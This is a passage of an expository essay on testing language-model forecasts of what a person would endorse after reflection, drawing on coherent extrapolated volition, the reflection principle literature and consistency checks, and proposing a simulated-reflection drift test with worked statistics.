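# Testing predictions of what people would endorse after reflection by their internal coherence

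## Predicting what someone would endorse after reflection

Reflective endorsement is what a person would accept after thinking longer, knowing more and hearing the arguments. It can differ a good deal from what they accept today. Someone may oppose a new road until they see on a map that it misses the village, or support a war and turn against it after ten years of reading. Predicting reflective endorsement means estimating what a person would accept after reflection that has not yet happened and often never will.

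Language models have made such estimates easy to produce. Anyone can describe a person to a model, name a moral or political claim, and prompt it to predict how that person would see the claim after an hour, a year or several decades of thought. The model will produce a prediction in each case, with much the same fluency. Researchers can test the one-hour prediction by having the person reflect for an hour and then asking for their view, but they can't do the same for several decades of reflection.

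### Asking for box A and wanting box B

Eliezer Yudkowsky first stated the idea as a goal for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what people should have a very powerful AI do, assuming they already knew how to make it pursue a goal reliably. In his opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrong and asks for box A. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B but hands him box A has done as he asked and has not helped him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. Fred would choose correctly if he knew one more fact, so it is easy to miss that saying he wants box B is a prediction.

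Prediction is harder when the same Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, has to decide how a powerful AI should behave. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he cannot yet ask. Different possible future Freds would reach different conclusions, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI acting for humanity as a whole should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. It should act only where those improved wishes agree. "Coherence" in his title means this agreement between people, which has little to do with its meaning in forecast testing, that one model's predictions fit together.

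*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the explanatory website Arbital, separates three ways to extrapolate a person, which are to suppose that they know more facts, have considered more arguments, or know themselves better. It also gives the main reason to extrapolate, which is that people's current values may be mistaken. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to find out what they would want after learning more would have given them a way to correct their mistakes.

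*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, allows the kinds of reliance on the model that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has talked of improving as a programmer might later regret having the model write it. To follow this rule, the model has to guess during an ordinary conversation what the person would endorse after reflection.

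*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, objects that Yudkowsky's criterion of correctness is still what humanity would want, so nobody can apply it without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes instead a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, part of which can be checked against the world today. The objection is fair when extrapolation is the final goal of a superintelligence. It has less force against smaller uses such as Anthropic's, where some guess about the user's later view is hard to avoid, but it correctly identifies the difficulty of finding anything to check a guess about distant reflection against.

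### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three quantities for judging how far to trust an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they still cover the ways a prediction of someone's later view can go wrong.

Spread covers cases in which the extrapolated volition becomes "unpredictable, intractable, or random". For example, there is spread if a person predictably has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, but not if they will predictably want one or predictably not want one.

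Muddle measures self-contradiction and inconsistency, including cases where a person will object whatever happens. In Yudkowsky's example, a person does not want a banana if they get one, but complains that they wanted one if they do not.

Yudkowsky called the person's actual decision "ground zero". Distance from it depends on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person's present self, and on how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At long distance, their present self would find the result incomprehensible, which is worse than finding it outrageous.

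He drew practical rules from these. Between friends, one should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. For an AI, he wanted distance and spread to weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". If our remote future selves have an 80 per cent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons that nobody now can grasp, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

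### Ana and the kidney

Ana is a hypothetical person, and the numbers about her are made up. Her credence that people should be allowed to sell a kidney, meaning her degree of confidence from 0 to 1 that this claim is right, is 0.30 today. If pressed for a yes or no, she would say no. A language model acting as forecaster reads a description of her and gives a probability of 0.60 that she would say yes after decades of reflection with full information.

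These two numbers do not measure the same thing. The 0.30 is Ana's confidence in a claim about kidneys, and the 0.60 is the model's confidence in a claim about Ana. (Philosophers have a rule for how a person's present credence should relate to her expected later one, the reflection principle, but it is a demand on Ana and not on the model.)

Depth is the amount of reflection that a forecast is about.

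| Depth | Reflection | Can anyone learn Ana's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none: today | Yes, by asking her |
| 1 | an evening with the best arguments | Yes, the same night |
| 2 | a year of study | In principle, a year later and at great cost |
| 3 | decades with full information | No |

Depth and distance tend to increase together, but they are different. Ana might spend decades on the question and be persuaded by one statistic about deaths on transplant waiting lists, which she would have accepted tonight. That is depth 3 at short distance. She might instead end up with reasons that would mean nothing to her now.

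Ana would show muddle if she condemned kidney sales wherever they were legal and condemned the ban wherever they were not. Her answer would then depend on where she was, so predicting it would mean predicting her circumstances. Spread is harder to see, because the 0.60 alone doesn't show whether Ana's decades of reflection could truly go either way or the model knows too little about her. Yudkowsky's definition of spread covers both, since he let the 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana come from fixed but unknown facts as well as from quantum chance.

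### Probability, expectation and a score

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. When exactly one of several things must happen, their probabilities add up to 1. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 0.60 was right, but about six hundred of a thousand such forecasts should come true.

An expectation is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket that pays 100 euros with probability 0.30 and otherwise nothing has an expectation of 30 euros, although it never pays 30 euros.

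The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.60 scores 0.16 if Ana says yes and 0.36 if she says no, while a forecast of 0.50 always scores 0.25. Exaggerating a forecast worsens the expected score. If the true chance is 0.60, a forecaster who reports 0.60 expects to score 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while one who reports 0.90 expects 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

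### An evening can be run

To check the model at depth 1, we record its forecast, give Ana the evening with the arguments, and then ask her for a yes or a no. We don't show her the forecast, because seeing it might change her view. One person's answer is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, so we repeat this with a few hundred people and compute the Brier score.

*DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment of about this size, recorded people's views before and after 4,088 conversations with a language model, which lasted ten minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of political questions and 1.30 on another. Some of that movement is probably the normal variation when people answer the same question twice. "An evening with the best arguments" also needs a careful definition, because opinions spread out after the conversations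 with the model but converged in earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the same questions after balanced briefings.

Language models do badly at predicting how people actually change their minds. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used the records of 526 American voters who took part in a 2019 deliberative poll, America in One Room. Five language models were given a profile of each voter, or of a sample of 100 for three of the models, and answered as that voter before and after a balanced briefing. On five questions about the opposing party, the real voters became less hostile by 0.21 points out of 10, while GPT-5.1 predicted that they would become more hostile by 0.50. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 predicted changes in the right direction but five to seven times too large, and DeepSeek V3 predicted almost no change. Part of the gap may come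 from the set-up, since the real voters had also met and deliberated while the simulated ones only read. But GPT-5.1 got the direction wrong even though it had given plausible opinions for the voters' starting point. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the two models they tested still shifted their answers by 0.75 points, so a good part of the predicted change had nothing to do with the arguments.

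Newer models do not clearly solve this problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6-sol and five other models to build agents from the survey records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents failed to reproduce either the panel's opening opinions or how those opinions changed. In a separate experiment on other policy questions, between 35 and 50 per cent of simulated citizens switched sides during a debate. In five of the six models, groups reached nearly the same result even when their members never saw one another's contributions.

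### Decades cannot

At depth 1 we can catch such errors by checking the forecast against real people's answers, but at depth 3 the same model could make the same errors and nobody would find out. Someone will want to use the forecast before Ana has had decades to reflect, and nobody has full information. Even if she did live through those decades, we would see only one of many possible outcomes, and too late. The forecaster also can't rely as safely on what similar people have done. The forum post *CEV* argues that ideology tells us little about how people behave from day to day, more about how they vote, and most about the universe they would design with unlimited power. If so, people who react alike to an evening's reading may well diverge over decades.

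### Testing without the answer

We can sometimes tell that a forecast is wrong before we know the outcome. Suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.70 and, in reply to a separate question, the chance of no rain at 0.50. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.20, so at least one of them is wrong. A forecaster who stood by both figures would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it stays dry. The seller would collect 1.20 euros and pay out exactly 1, making a sure profit of 20 cents. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* uses this kind of sure profit as its main measure of inconsistency, which applies, for example, when a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same presidential election.

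*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general way to find a model's errors without knowing the correct answers. One looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and checks whether the model's answers are related in that way. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Negation is the simplest case. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should also leave the forecast unchanged, and the forecast 100-metre world record should never rise from one year to the next. Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies both in language models' forecasts and in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet for 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such boards, the engine's evaluations of equivalent positions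 differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The questions must be chosen carefully so that the logical relation being tested actually holds. "Ana will say no" is not the negation of "Ana will say yes", because she may end up undecided, so a model can coherently give 0.60 to yes and 0.25 to no. The negation is "Ana will not say yes", and the model should give that 0.40.

Sums like this catch only the crudest faults. Four finer tests check whether forecasts about reflection are consistent with one another. Most of them use simulated reflection, in which the model writes an account of what Ana reads, hears and thinks up to some depth. Each account is one branch. The drift test checks whether forecasts keep moving in a direction that was predictable beforehand as the simulated reflection proceeds. The test of conservation of expected evidence weights the forecast at the end of each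 branch by that branch's probability and compares the average with the starting forecast. The test of agreement between depths compares the model's direct forecast for depth 3 with the one implied by its forecasts about depths 1 and 2. The order test gives the simulated Ana the same arguments in different orders and compares the resulting forecasts.

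## Whether the forecaster or the person must be coherent

All four tests look for forecasts that don't fit together. A model can produce these because it contradicts itself or because it consistently describes a person who is swayed by whatever she heard last. If the simulated Ana moves closer to yes with every article she reads, we need to know whether the forecaster or Ana was supposed to be coherent before we call that a fault. The forecaster's probabilities must obey the laws of probability whatever Ana is like, but Ana's own credence has to stay steady on average only under certain conditions, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s.

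### Trusting one's later self

Bas van Fraassen stated the reflection principle in 1984, and *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) is his longer defence of it. For a claim A, it reads

P(A | p_t(A) = x) = x,

where P is a person's credence now and p_t(A) is the credence she will have in A at a later time t. If Ana supposes that she will be 0.60 confident of something next year, then on that supposition she should be 0.60 confident of it now. It follows that her present credence equals the average of the credences she may come to have, each weighted by how likely she thinks it. If she thinks a year of study is equally likely to leave her at 0.10 or at 0.50, she should be at 0.30 today. If the two possibilities are 0.50 and 0.70, then 0.30 is too low.

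Van Fraassen's original argument was a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money for certain. It works like the pair of rain tickets in the earlier example, except that the bets are made at different times. A bet has to be on something that can be settled, so this example replaces Ana's moral claim with a related factual one, that legal sales would shorten the waiting list for transplants. She gives it a probability of 0.30 and is sure that in a year she will give it 0.60. Today she is willing to sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays one euro if the claim is true. Next year she will be willing to buy the ticket back for 60 cents. If she makes both trades, she loses 30 cents whether or not the claim is true.

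If Ana is unsure what probability she will end up giving the claim, the bookmaker needs three bets. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives their general form. Suppose Ana sees a 0.50 chance that her probability will reach 0.60, and a 0.30 chance that the claim is true if it does. The bookmaker buys a ticket on the claim from her today for 30 cents, and the sale is cancelled if she does not reach 0.60. He also bets her 15 cents at even odds that she will not reach it. If she does, he sells her a ticket on the same claim for 60 cents. Ana considers each bet fair when she makes it. The bookmaker's gains, in cents, are as follows.

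| What happens | Ticket bought today | Side bet | Ticket sold next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana reaches 0.60, claim true | +70 | −15 | −40 | +15 |
| Ana reaches 0.60, claim false | −30 | −15 | +60 | +15 |
| Ana does not reach 0.60 | 0 | +15 | no bet | +15 |

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to base the principle on bets, because they bring a possibly over-simple theory of decision into a question about opinion. He instead used the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news and updates it overnight by following a written manual. Suppose somebody reads the manual and finds that every possible batch of overnight data would bring the morning figure below 20 per cent. The evening figure was meant to be the best available estimate of the morning one, but the forecaster's own procedures guarantee that it is too high. Van Fraassen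 drew a weaker rule from this, General Reflection, which says that my present opinion must lie within the range of opinions I think I may come to have. Ana's present 0.30 satisfies this rule if she thinks a year of study might leave her anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90, however likely she thinks the high end is.

### Later selves that deserve no trust

The principle gives the wrong answer when a later self does not deserve trust. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. By the principle, someone who knows she is about to take it should already be 99 per cent sure that she can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti, and you expect to forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. By the principle, you should now assign a probability of 0.10 to the claim that you are eating spaghetti.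 Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will convince him that steering for the rocks brings happiness, and he is right not to believe this beforehand.

Van Fraassen's first answer was that a person who repeats what a hypnotist has planted has no opinion of her own at that moment, any more than a dead person has, so there is nothing for her present opinion to match. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, calls this a strange recourse, and it is strained when applied to someone who has been drinking and confidently says she is fit to drive. For cases like that, van Fraassen appealed to integrity. He imagined a scientist whose team has shown that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and who learns that his own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen held that the scientist should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons,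 rather than conclude that he will become a materialist, because his opinions are his to manage, unlike the greying of his hair.

Whether or not this defence succeeds, only the person herself can use it. Ana can promise to take care, but a forecaster who has read a description of her cannot promise on her behalf. To the forecaster, her future opinions are something to predict, much as her hair is. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, connect the principle with van Fraassen's view that a person who states her credence is making a commitment, rather than merely describing herself, as the rival view holds. A model that gives a figure for Ana's credence can only be describing her.

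Briggs's restricted version of the principle, Qualified Reflection, applies only to someone who is certain of two things. The first is that she will conditionalise, which means that after learning B (and nothing more) her credence in A will equal her current credence in A given B. The second is that whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true. Given these certainties and a few idealising assumptions, such as that she knows her own credences, the principle follows from the axioms of probability without an argument about bets. It does not apply to the drug-taker, the diner or Ulysses, because none of them meets both conditions.

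Almost everyone does, since hardly anyone is certain of reasoning perfectly for a year. So Briggs also gives a formula for partial trust, Distorted Reflection:

P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will then support. Briggs illustrates it with a magician, Persi, who reports on a fair coin. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows how it landed. If he doesn't, he guesses. He is so eloquent that you will believe him completely whether he knows or is guessing. If he convinces you that the coin landed heads, the chance that it did is 0.90 plus half of the remaining 0.10, or 0.95. D is therefore 0.05, and you should discount your later certainty by that much, from 1 to 0.95.

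This formula holds for any coherent person because it rearranges the definition of D. It is useful for identifying what a person distrusts. If Ana accepts that decades of reflection would take her to 0.60 but stays at 0.30, she expects those decades to mislead her by 0.30.

A person might have good reason not to adopt now the view she expects to hold after reflection. The closest of Briggs's cases is a doctoral programme at the imaginary William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. An agnostic applicant thinks it 90 per cent likely that she would become a believer there. If she thinks the programme would distort her judgement, that prediction should not change what she believes now. If she thinks it would teach her to recognise evidence she now misses, the prediction should already make her more inclined to believe. If she thinks it would do some of both,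 she may give the prediction partial weight. Someone who expects decades among moral philosophers, or among patients waiting for a kidney, to change her view can see the change in the same three ways.

Briggs defends the principle against one supposed counterexample. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has a groundbreaking result, but knows that most such scientists justifiably come to doubt theirs within three months. It seems wrong for her to give up the result before any contrary evidence has arrived. Briggs replies that if she really expects true and unmisleading evidence against it, she should lower her confidence now. Likewise, if Ana learned that most people who start where she is and study the question for a year end up near 0.60 because of true things they found out, she should move toward 0.60 now.

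The bets still win the bookmaker 15 cents from anyone who breaks the original principle. Briggs argues that they reveal self-doubt, which is not in itself a fault. The bets lose in every situation in which the person would accept them all, but the same bets don't lose in every possible situation, as bets against someone with contradictory credences do. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a reply to Briggs, challenges this distinction with an example in which the spaghetti-eater only suspects that she will forget. If we add that she will know tomorrow what her credence then is, perhaps because someone will offer her a bet, she becomes incoherent by Briggs's test, although her reasoning hasn't changed. If this objection is right, the betting arguments for conditionalising and for the reflection principle either both succeed or both fail. Both sides agree, though, that a person may coherently expect her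 own judgement to lapse, which is what matters for Ana.

### What remains of the principle

Others have since defended weaker versions of the principle. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, offers an undogmatic reading of the betting arguments, then derives reflection principles without bets, from the aim of minimising expected inaccuracy. The link with accuracy is unsurprising, because the average of Ana's possible later credences has a smaller expected squared distance from them than any other number. If she is equally likely to end at 0.10 or 0.50, the expected squared distance is 0.04 for a credence of 0.30 and 0.05 for a credence of 0.20.

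Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, drops the requirement that what a person learns be true. His Weak General Reflection Principle says that a person's present credences, taken together, must be a weighted average of the sets of credences she might have later. If they are not, she would accept bets that together are certain to lose her money, and another set of present and later credences would be more accurate in total however the world turned out. A stronger version, which gives some weight to every set of credences she might have later, is supported by a betting argument but not by an accuracy argument.

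The credences have to be taken all together because checking one claim at a time can miss incoherence between them. Suppose Ana has credence 0.30 that kidney sales should be allowed and 0.60 that paid surrogacy should be, and that reflection would move both credences to 1 or both to 0. Each credence lies between 0 and 1, so each passes on its own. But any weighted average of the two outcomes gives both claims the same value, so no weighting yields 0.30 for one and 0.60 for the other.

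Pettigrew's weights need not equal the chances that Ana assigns to the outcomes, so his principle is looser than van Fraassen's original one. The two must be equal when each outcome would make her certain of a different fact. Her credence in each fact would then be 1 in one outcome and 0 in the others, so the weighted average of those credences equals the weight of that outcome.

Spohn considers the opposite case, in which the later self is the worse one. He proposes trusting whichever of the two states one takes to be better. If I believe today that my dentist's appointment is on Tuesday, and I suppose that tomorrow I will be muddled and think it is on Wednesday, I still believe it is on Tuesday. If I have forgotten something that I knew yesterday, my best guess today should be an average of what I may have believed then. Spohn lets the person whose credences they are judge first which state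 is better. We may argue with her afterwards about hunches or epiphanies, but the principle applies according to her own assessment.

He leaves one case unsolved, which is a problem for long forecasts. When someone forgets some things and then learns others, she can neither trust her final beliefs nor dismiss them. She would have to work out what she would think if she had learned without forgetting. Any real person who studies for decades both forgets and learns. The definition of depth 3 avoids this problem by stipulating "full information", but the forecast is then about a life that nobody will live.

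### Two requirements

The forecaster's side of the matter is much simpler. Let Y be the event that Ana would say yes after decades with full information, to which the model gives 0.60. Her first evening with the arguments will either warm her to the idea or not. Y has to come about in one of those two ways, so

P(Y) = P(warms) × P(Y | warms) + P(does not) × P(Y | does not).

If the model gives her a 0.40 chance of warming, and gives Y a probability of 0.90 if she does and 0.40 if she does not, the right-hand side is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 and the forecasts agree. If it instead gave Y 0.70 when she does not warm, the right-hand side would be 0.78 and at least one forecast would have to change. This is the simplest form of the law of iterated expectations, and a forecaster is coherent if its forecasts obey that law. Conservation of expected evidence is the same law applied to what one may learn.

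The equation does not assume that Ana is rational, so a forecaster can make coherent predictions about her even if she is irrational. She may be vain or forgetful, or she may agree with whoever speaks last, in which case the forecaster mainly needs to know the order of speakers.

Coherence of the person concerns a different quantity, Ana's credence in the claim about kidneys, and requires that the predicted later values average out at today's 0.30. The reflection principle supports this requirement only if Ana now regards the reflection ahead of her as learning. The principle also applies only to Ana's own expectation of her later credence, and the model may have information that she lacks. Suppose its training data included figures on deaths among patients waiting for a kidney, and Ana has never seen them. The model can then rightly forecast that her credence will rise when she reads them.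 Ana cannot tell whether they would raise or lower her credence, so she is right to stay at 0.30. Drift in her predicted credence therefore counts against her coherence only if she could have foreseen it herself.

Her 0.30 today and the 0.60 at depth 3 are therefore consistent for the forecaster, because the equation above does not relate them. But the pair fails as a description of a person without drift. Showing this takes a little care because the 0.60 is not one of Ana's credences.

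### The trap in yes-or-no answers

Suppose that decades with full information would settle the question for Ana, leaving her at credence 1 or 0. She would say yes only if she ended at 1, so the chance that she says yes equals her expected final credence. A forecast of 0.60 therefore implies an expected final credence of 0.60, twice her current credence. Without drift, the forecast would have to be 0.30.

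A forecast of 0.30 can look like drift to someone who compares Ana's yes-or-no answers, even though her credence has not changed. Her credence is below one half, so she would say no today however often we asked, and the chance of a yes at depth 0 is zero. At depth 3 it is 0.30, a rise in a direction anyone could have predicted. In the same way, someone who gives rain tomorrow a 0.30 chance and has to answer yes or no will say no, yet it will rain on three such days in ten. The rise occurs because today's yes-or-no answer leaves out the 0.30 chance, which affects the answers only once the matter is settled.

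Reflection may also leave her uncertain, and then the chance that she says yes is even weaker evidence about drift. In each row of this table, her credence has no drift, and she says yes only if it ends above 0.50.

| Where reflection may leave her credence | Average | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with chance 0.30, 0 with chance 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 or 0.20, equally likely | 0.30 | 0 |
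| 0.55 or 0.05, equally likely | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The chance of a yes has a ceiling, however. If that chance is q, the yes outcomes contribute more than 0.50 × q to Ana's average later credence, which is 0.30 without drift, so q must be below 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The model's forecast is exactly 0.60, which a drift-free Ana cannot reach even if reflection would leave her partly undecided. A forecast of 0.55 would have been possible. In general, without drift, someone with credence c who says yes only above a threshold t can have any chance of a later yes below c/t. A more cautious Ana who needed 0.75 before saying yes would have a ceiling of 0.40. It is better to check a person's coherence with forecasts of both her later credence and her answer.

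### Thinking that nobody has done yet

Conditionalising suits a person who has already worked out what every possible piece of evidence would imply, and Ana hasn't. On her evening with the best arguments, she might notice that her objection to selling a kidney applies just as well to dangerous paid work. She could have noticed this without learning any new fact about the world. A perfect Bayesian, who only ever conditionalises, would have had nothing to learn from it.

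*Diachronic Dutch Books* gives a good example of the gap. A spectator at a chess game hears from a very reliable master that one of the players can force mate in two moves. She knows the rules, so in principle she can work out which player it is. She thinks through the moves quickly and gets the right answer, but she isn't certain that she reasoned correctly. It would be harsh to call her incoherent, because few people could meet that standard.

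The question is whether the reflection principle applies to people who change their minds by thinking. Richard Jeffrey held that opinion can reasonably shift without any new certainty. In his example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away with new credences about its colour, without becoming sure of any statement that would explain the change. Brian Skyrms developed this position, known as radical probabilism. Van Fraassen also rejected the idea that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, and he valued the reflection principle partly as a rule for people who do not conditionalise. Pettigrew's theorems apply to Jeffrey's example because they concern the credences a person may end up with, however she gets there. They also apply to Ana's thought about dangerous work, if she can list the credences such thoughts might leave her with.

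Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, models a reasoner that has not finished thinking. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the long run, its probability for a statement comes to match its expectation of the probability it will assign later. A reasoner can therefore avoid foreseeable drift in its probabilities before it has finished thinking. But the proof only covers behavior in the limit, so it does not bound how far an actual person's probabilities may drift over a short time.

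### When reflection changes what someone cares about

Whether people should be allowed to sell a kidney depends partly on facts, such as what happens to donors, and partly on how much weight one gives to bodily freedom against the exploitation of poor people. Reflection could change Ana's view of either. Spohn restricts his principles to empirical claims. He also argues that every change of opinion must be for the better or for the worse, because opinions are judged by a single standard, truth. He says there are many standards for the kind of person one wants to be, and a change in that may be neither better nor worse. If weighing freedom against exploitation is more like deciding what kind of person to be, then "learning that she now trusts" may not clearly apply to part of Ana's reflection.

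Van Fraassen treated values and opinions alike. In his example, a boy named Pierino will swap one block for three marbles today and knows that in a year he will swap one marble for three blocks. Pierino sells three marbles for a block now and buys them back next year for nine blocks, which leaves him eight blocks poorer. The loss is undeniable, but it is much less clear that Pierino is wrong to expect to like marbles more next year. If he is, most children make the same mistake.

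Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a principle about desires that avoids this. He argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. His version of this for desires, Desire Reflection, has the same form as van Fraassen's rule. On the supposition that my later desire for A will have strength x, my desire for A should have strength x now. *Desire Reflection*, a 2008 blog post, sketches a proof that the principle follows from reflection about beliefs, provided the later desire is a rational response to new information. A note in the published *No Regrets* makes clear that the principle does not forbid people to foresee changes in their tastes. If Ana expects to find out that kidney donors do well, she should already want sales allowed as much as she expects to want it then. If she expects only to care less about exploitation as she gets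 older and richer, the principle does not require her to change what she wants now.

Later approval can also come from attachment. Elizabeth Harman has examined reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it". A teenager who has a baby may well be glad of it for the rest of her life because she will love that child, but this does not show that she ought to have one now. Similarly, Ana might spend decades married to a man who is alive because he bought a kidney. She would then be glad, sincerely and with full information, that somebody had sold it. A forecaster should count this possibility towards the chance that she says yes, but Ana has little reason today to treat it as an argument for saying yes.

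### Whether any of this binds a language model

Some philosophers doubt that a language model can be irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that the answer depends on training. A model that has only learned to continue text does what it was trained to do when it reproduces the contradictions in that text. If developers then train it for truthfulness, its internal states may come to aim at truth. In that case, a familiar argument for coherence in people also applies to the model. For any credences that break the axioms of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. They conclude that norms of coherence at a single time apply to such models. Norms for changing one's mind over time do not yet apply to many of them, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, and because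 retraining or editing changes its beliefs from outside.

Hofweber and colleagues were writing in 2024, and a model that looks things up while it works has a better claim to having evidence than the models they had in mind. But the requirement on the forecaster does not depend on this. The model can supply every number in the equation for Y without learning anything in between: the chance that Ana warms to the idea, the chance of a later yes if she does, and the overall chance. These forecasts all come from one system in one state, so the norm is of the kind that Hofweber and colleagues accept. The case is slightly less clean when we give the model an account of Ana's evening as though it had happened and ask for a new forecast. For someone who conditionalises, supposing something and learning it lead to the same number. A model might treat them differently, so a tester should know which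 of the two a given prompt amounts to.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to read a model's credence off its word probabilities, by dividing the probability of an affirmative reply by the probability of an affirmative or a negative one. If the model answers the question about Ana with some form of yes with probability 0.45, some form of no with probability 0.30, and an evasion with probability 0.25, its credence is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.60. They deliberately leave open whether the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. If they don't, the model still has credences, but they are bad ones. They warn that the cause may be hard to identify, since an inconsistent answer could be a failure of reasoning or a faithful copy of inconsistent text.

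This hardly matters to someone who has to use the forecasts. Her beliefs must follow the laws of probability even if those laws apply no more to the model than to a thermometer. She cannot coherently believe both that Ana has a 0.60 chance of saying yes and that Ana has a 0.78 chance.

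## Testing whether a forecast drifts as simulated reflection proceeds

Someone found the clash between 0.60 and 0.78 by asking about two ways Ana's evening might go and doing the arithmetic. A real evening could go in thousands of ways, too many to list, but a language model can write out a sample of them, and we can ask it for a new forecast at the end of each one. If the new forecasts average well above 0.60, the model's own expectations about the evening were already a reason for a higher initial forecast.

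Each forecast is of the same event, that Ana would say yes at depth 3, but the model reads a different amount of simulated reflection before making it. Ana's own credence may rise all evening without any fault in the model, but if the model expects her to warm to the idea tonight, its first forecast should already account for that. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, note that the size of the next change may be predictable even though its direction should not be. For example, when there is little left to learn, the next change will probably be small.

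### Forty simulated evenings

First, the model makes its depth 3 forecast from the description of Ana alone. The question should state that her decades of reflection begin with an evening spent on the best arguments. Otherwise, the simulated evening will add information that was missing from the first question, and the forecast could change for a good reason.

Next, the model writes a branch to depth 1, covering what Ana reads that evening, whom she talks to and what she makes of it. In a fresh conversation, we give the model the description and this account and repeat the depth 3 question word for word. We leave out the earlier forecast because the model might otherwise stay close to it. We do this 40 times, with a new account each time.

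Suppose the first forecast is 0.60 and the 40 later forecasts, one from each branch, have a mean of 0.72. Their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the mean, is 0.20. The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary between sets of 40 branches. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of branches, here 0.20/√40, or about 0.03. The gap of 0.12 between the mean and the first forecast is nearly four standard errors. A coherent forecaster would show a gap of more than two standard errors only about once in twenty tests.

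A plain average across branches is correct only if each kind of evening comes up as often as the model thinks it would happen. Asking forty separate times for "an account of Ana's evening" roughly does this, because likely evenings come up more often than unlikely ones. Asking for forty contrasting evenings does not, because an evening with a 1 per cent chance then counts as much as one with a 30 per cent chance. Asking for a vivid account may also produce too many changes of mind, because they make better stories than evenings that leave Ana's view unchanged. A tester who wants contrasting evenings needs to get the model's probability for each one and weight the average accordingly.

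Reading any account, whatever its topic, may shift the forecast. Wali and Tayyab's simulated voters changed their answers even after reading articles on pasta and gardening. To measure this, we can write a separate set of branches in which Ana spends an earlier evening reading about gardening, and ask for the depth 3 forecast after each. These forecasts should still average about 0.60. If they average 0.66, half of the apparent drift is probably unrelated to kidneys.

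### How many branches the test needs

Forty branches were enough to detect a drift of 0.12, but detecting a smaller one takes more. Suppose we want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drift of 0.05 if it exists (80 per cent power), and at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no drift.

With n branches, the standard error is 0.20/√n. The mean of a large sample follows a bell curve around the true value, and 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. We therefore report drift only when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift is 0.05, the measured gap scatters around 0.05, and it has an 80 per cent chance of exceeding any point that lies 0.84 standard errors below 0.05. So 0.05 must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

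2.80 × 0.20/√n = 0.05, so n = (2.80 × 0.20/0.05)² = 11.2² ≈ 125.

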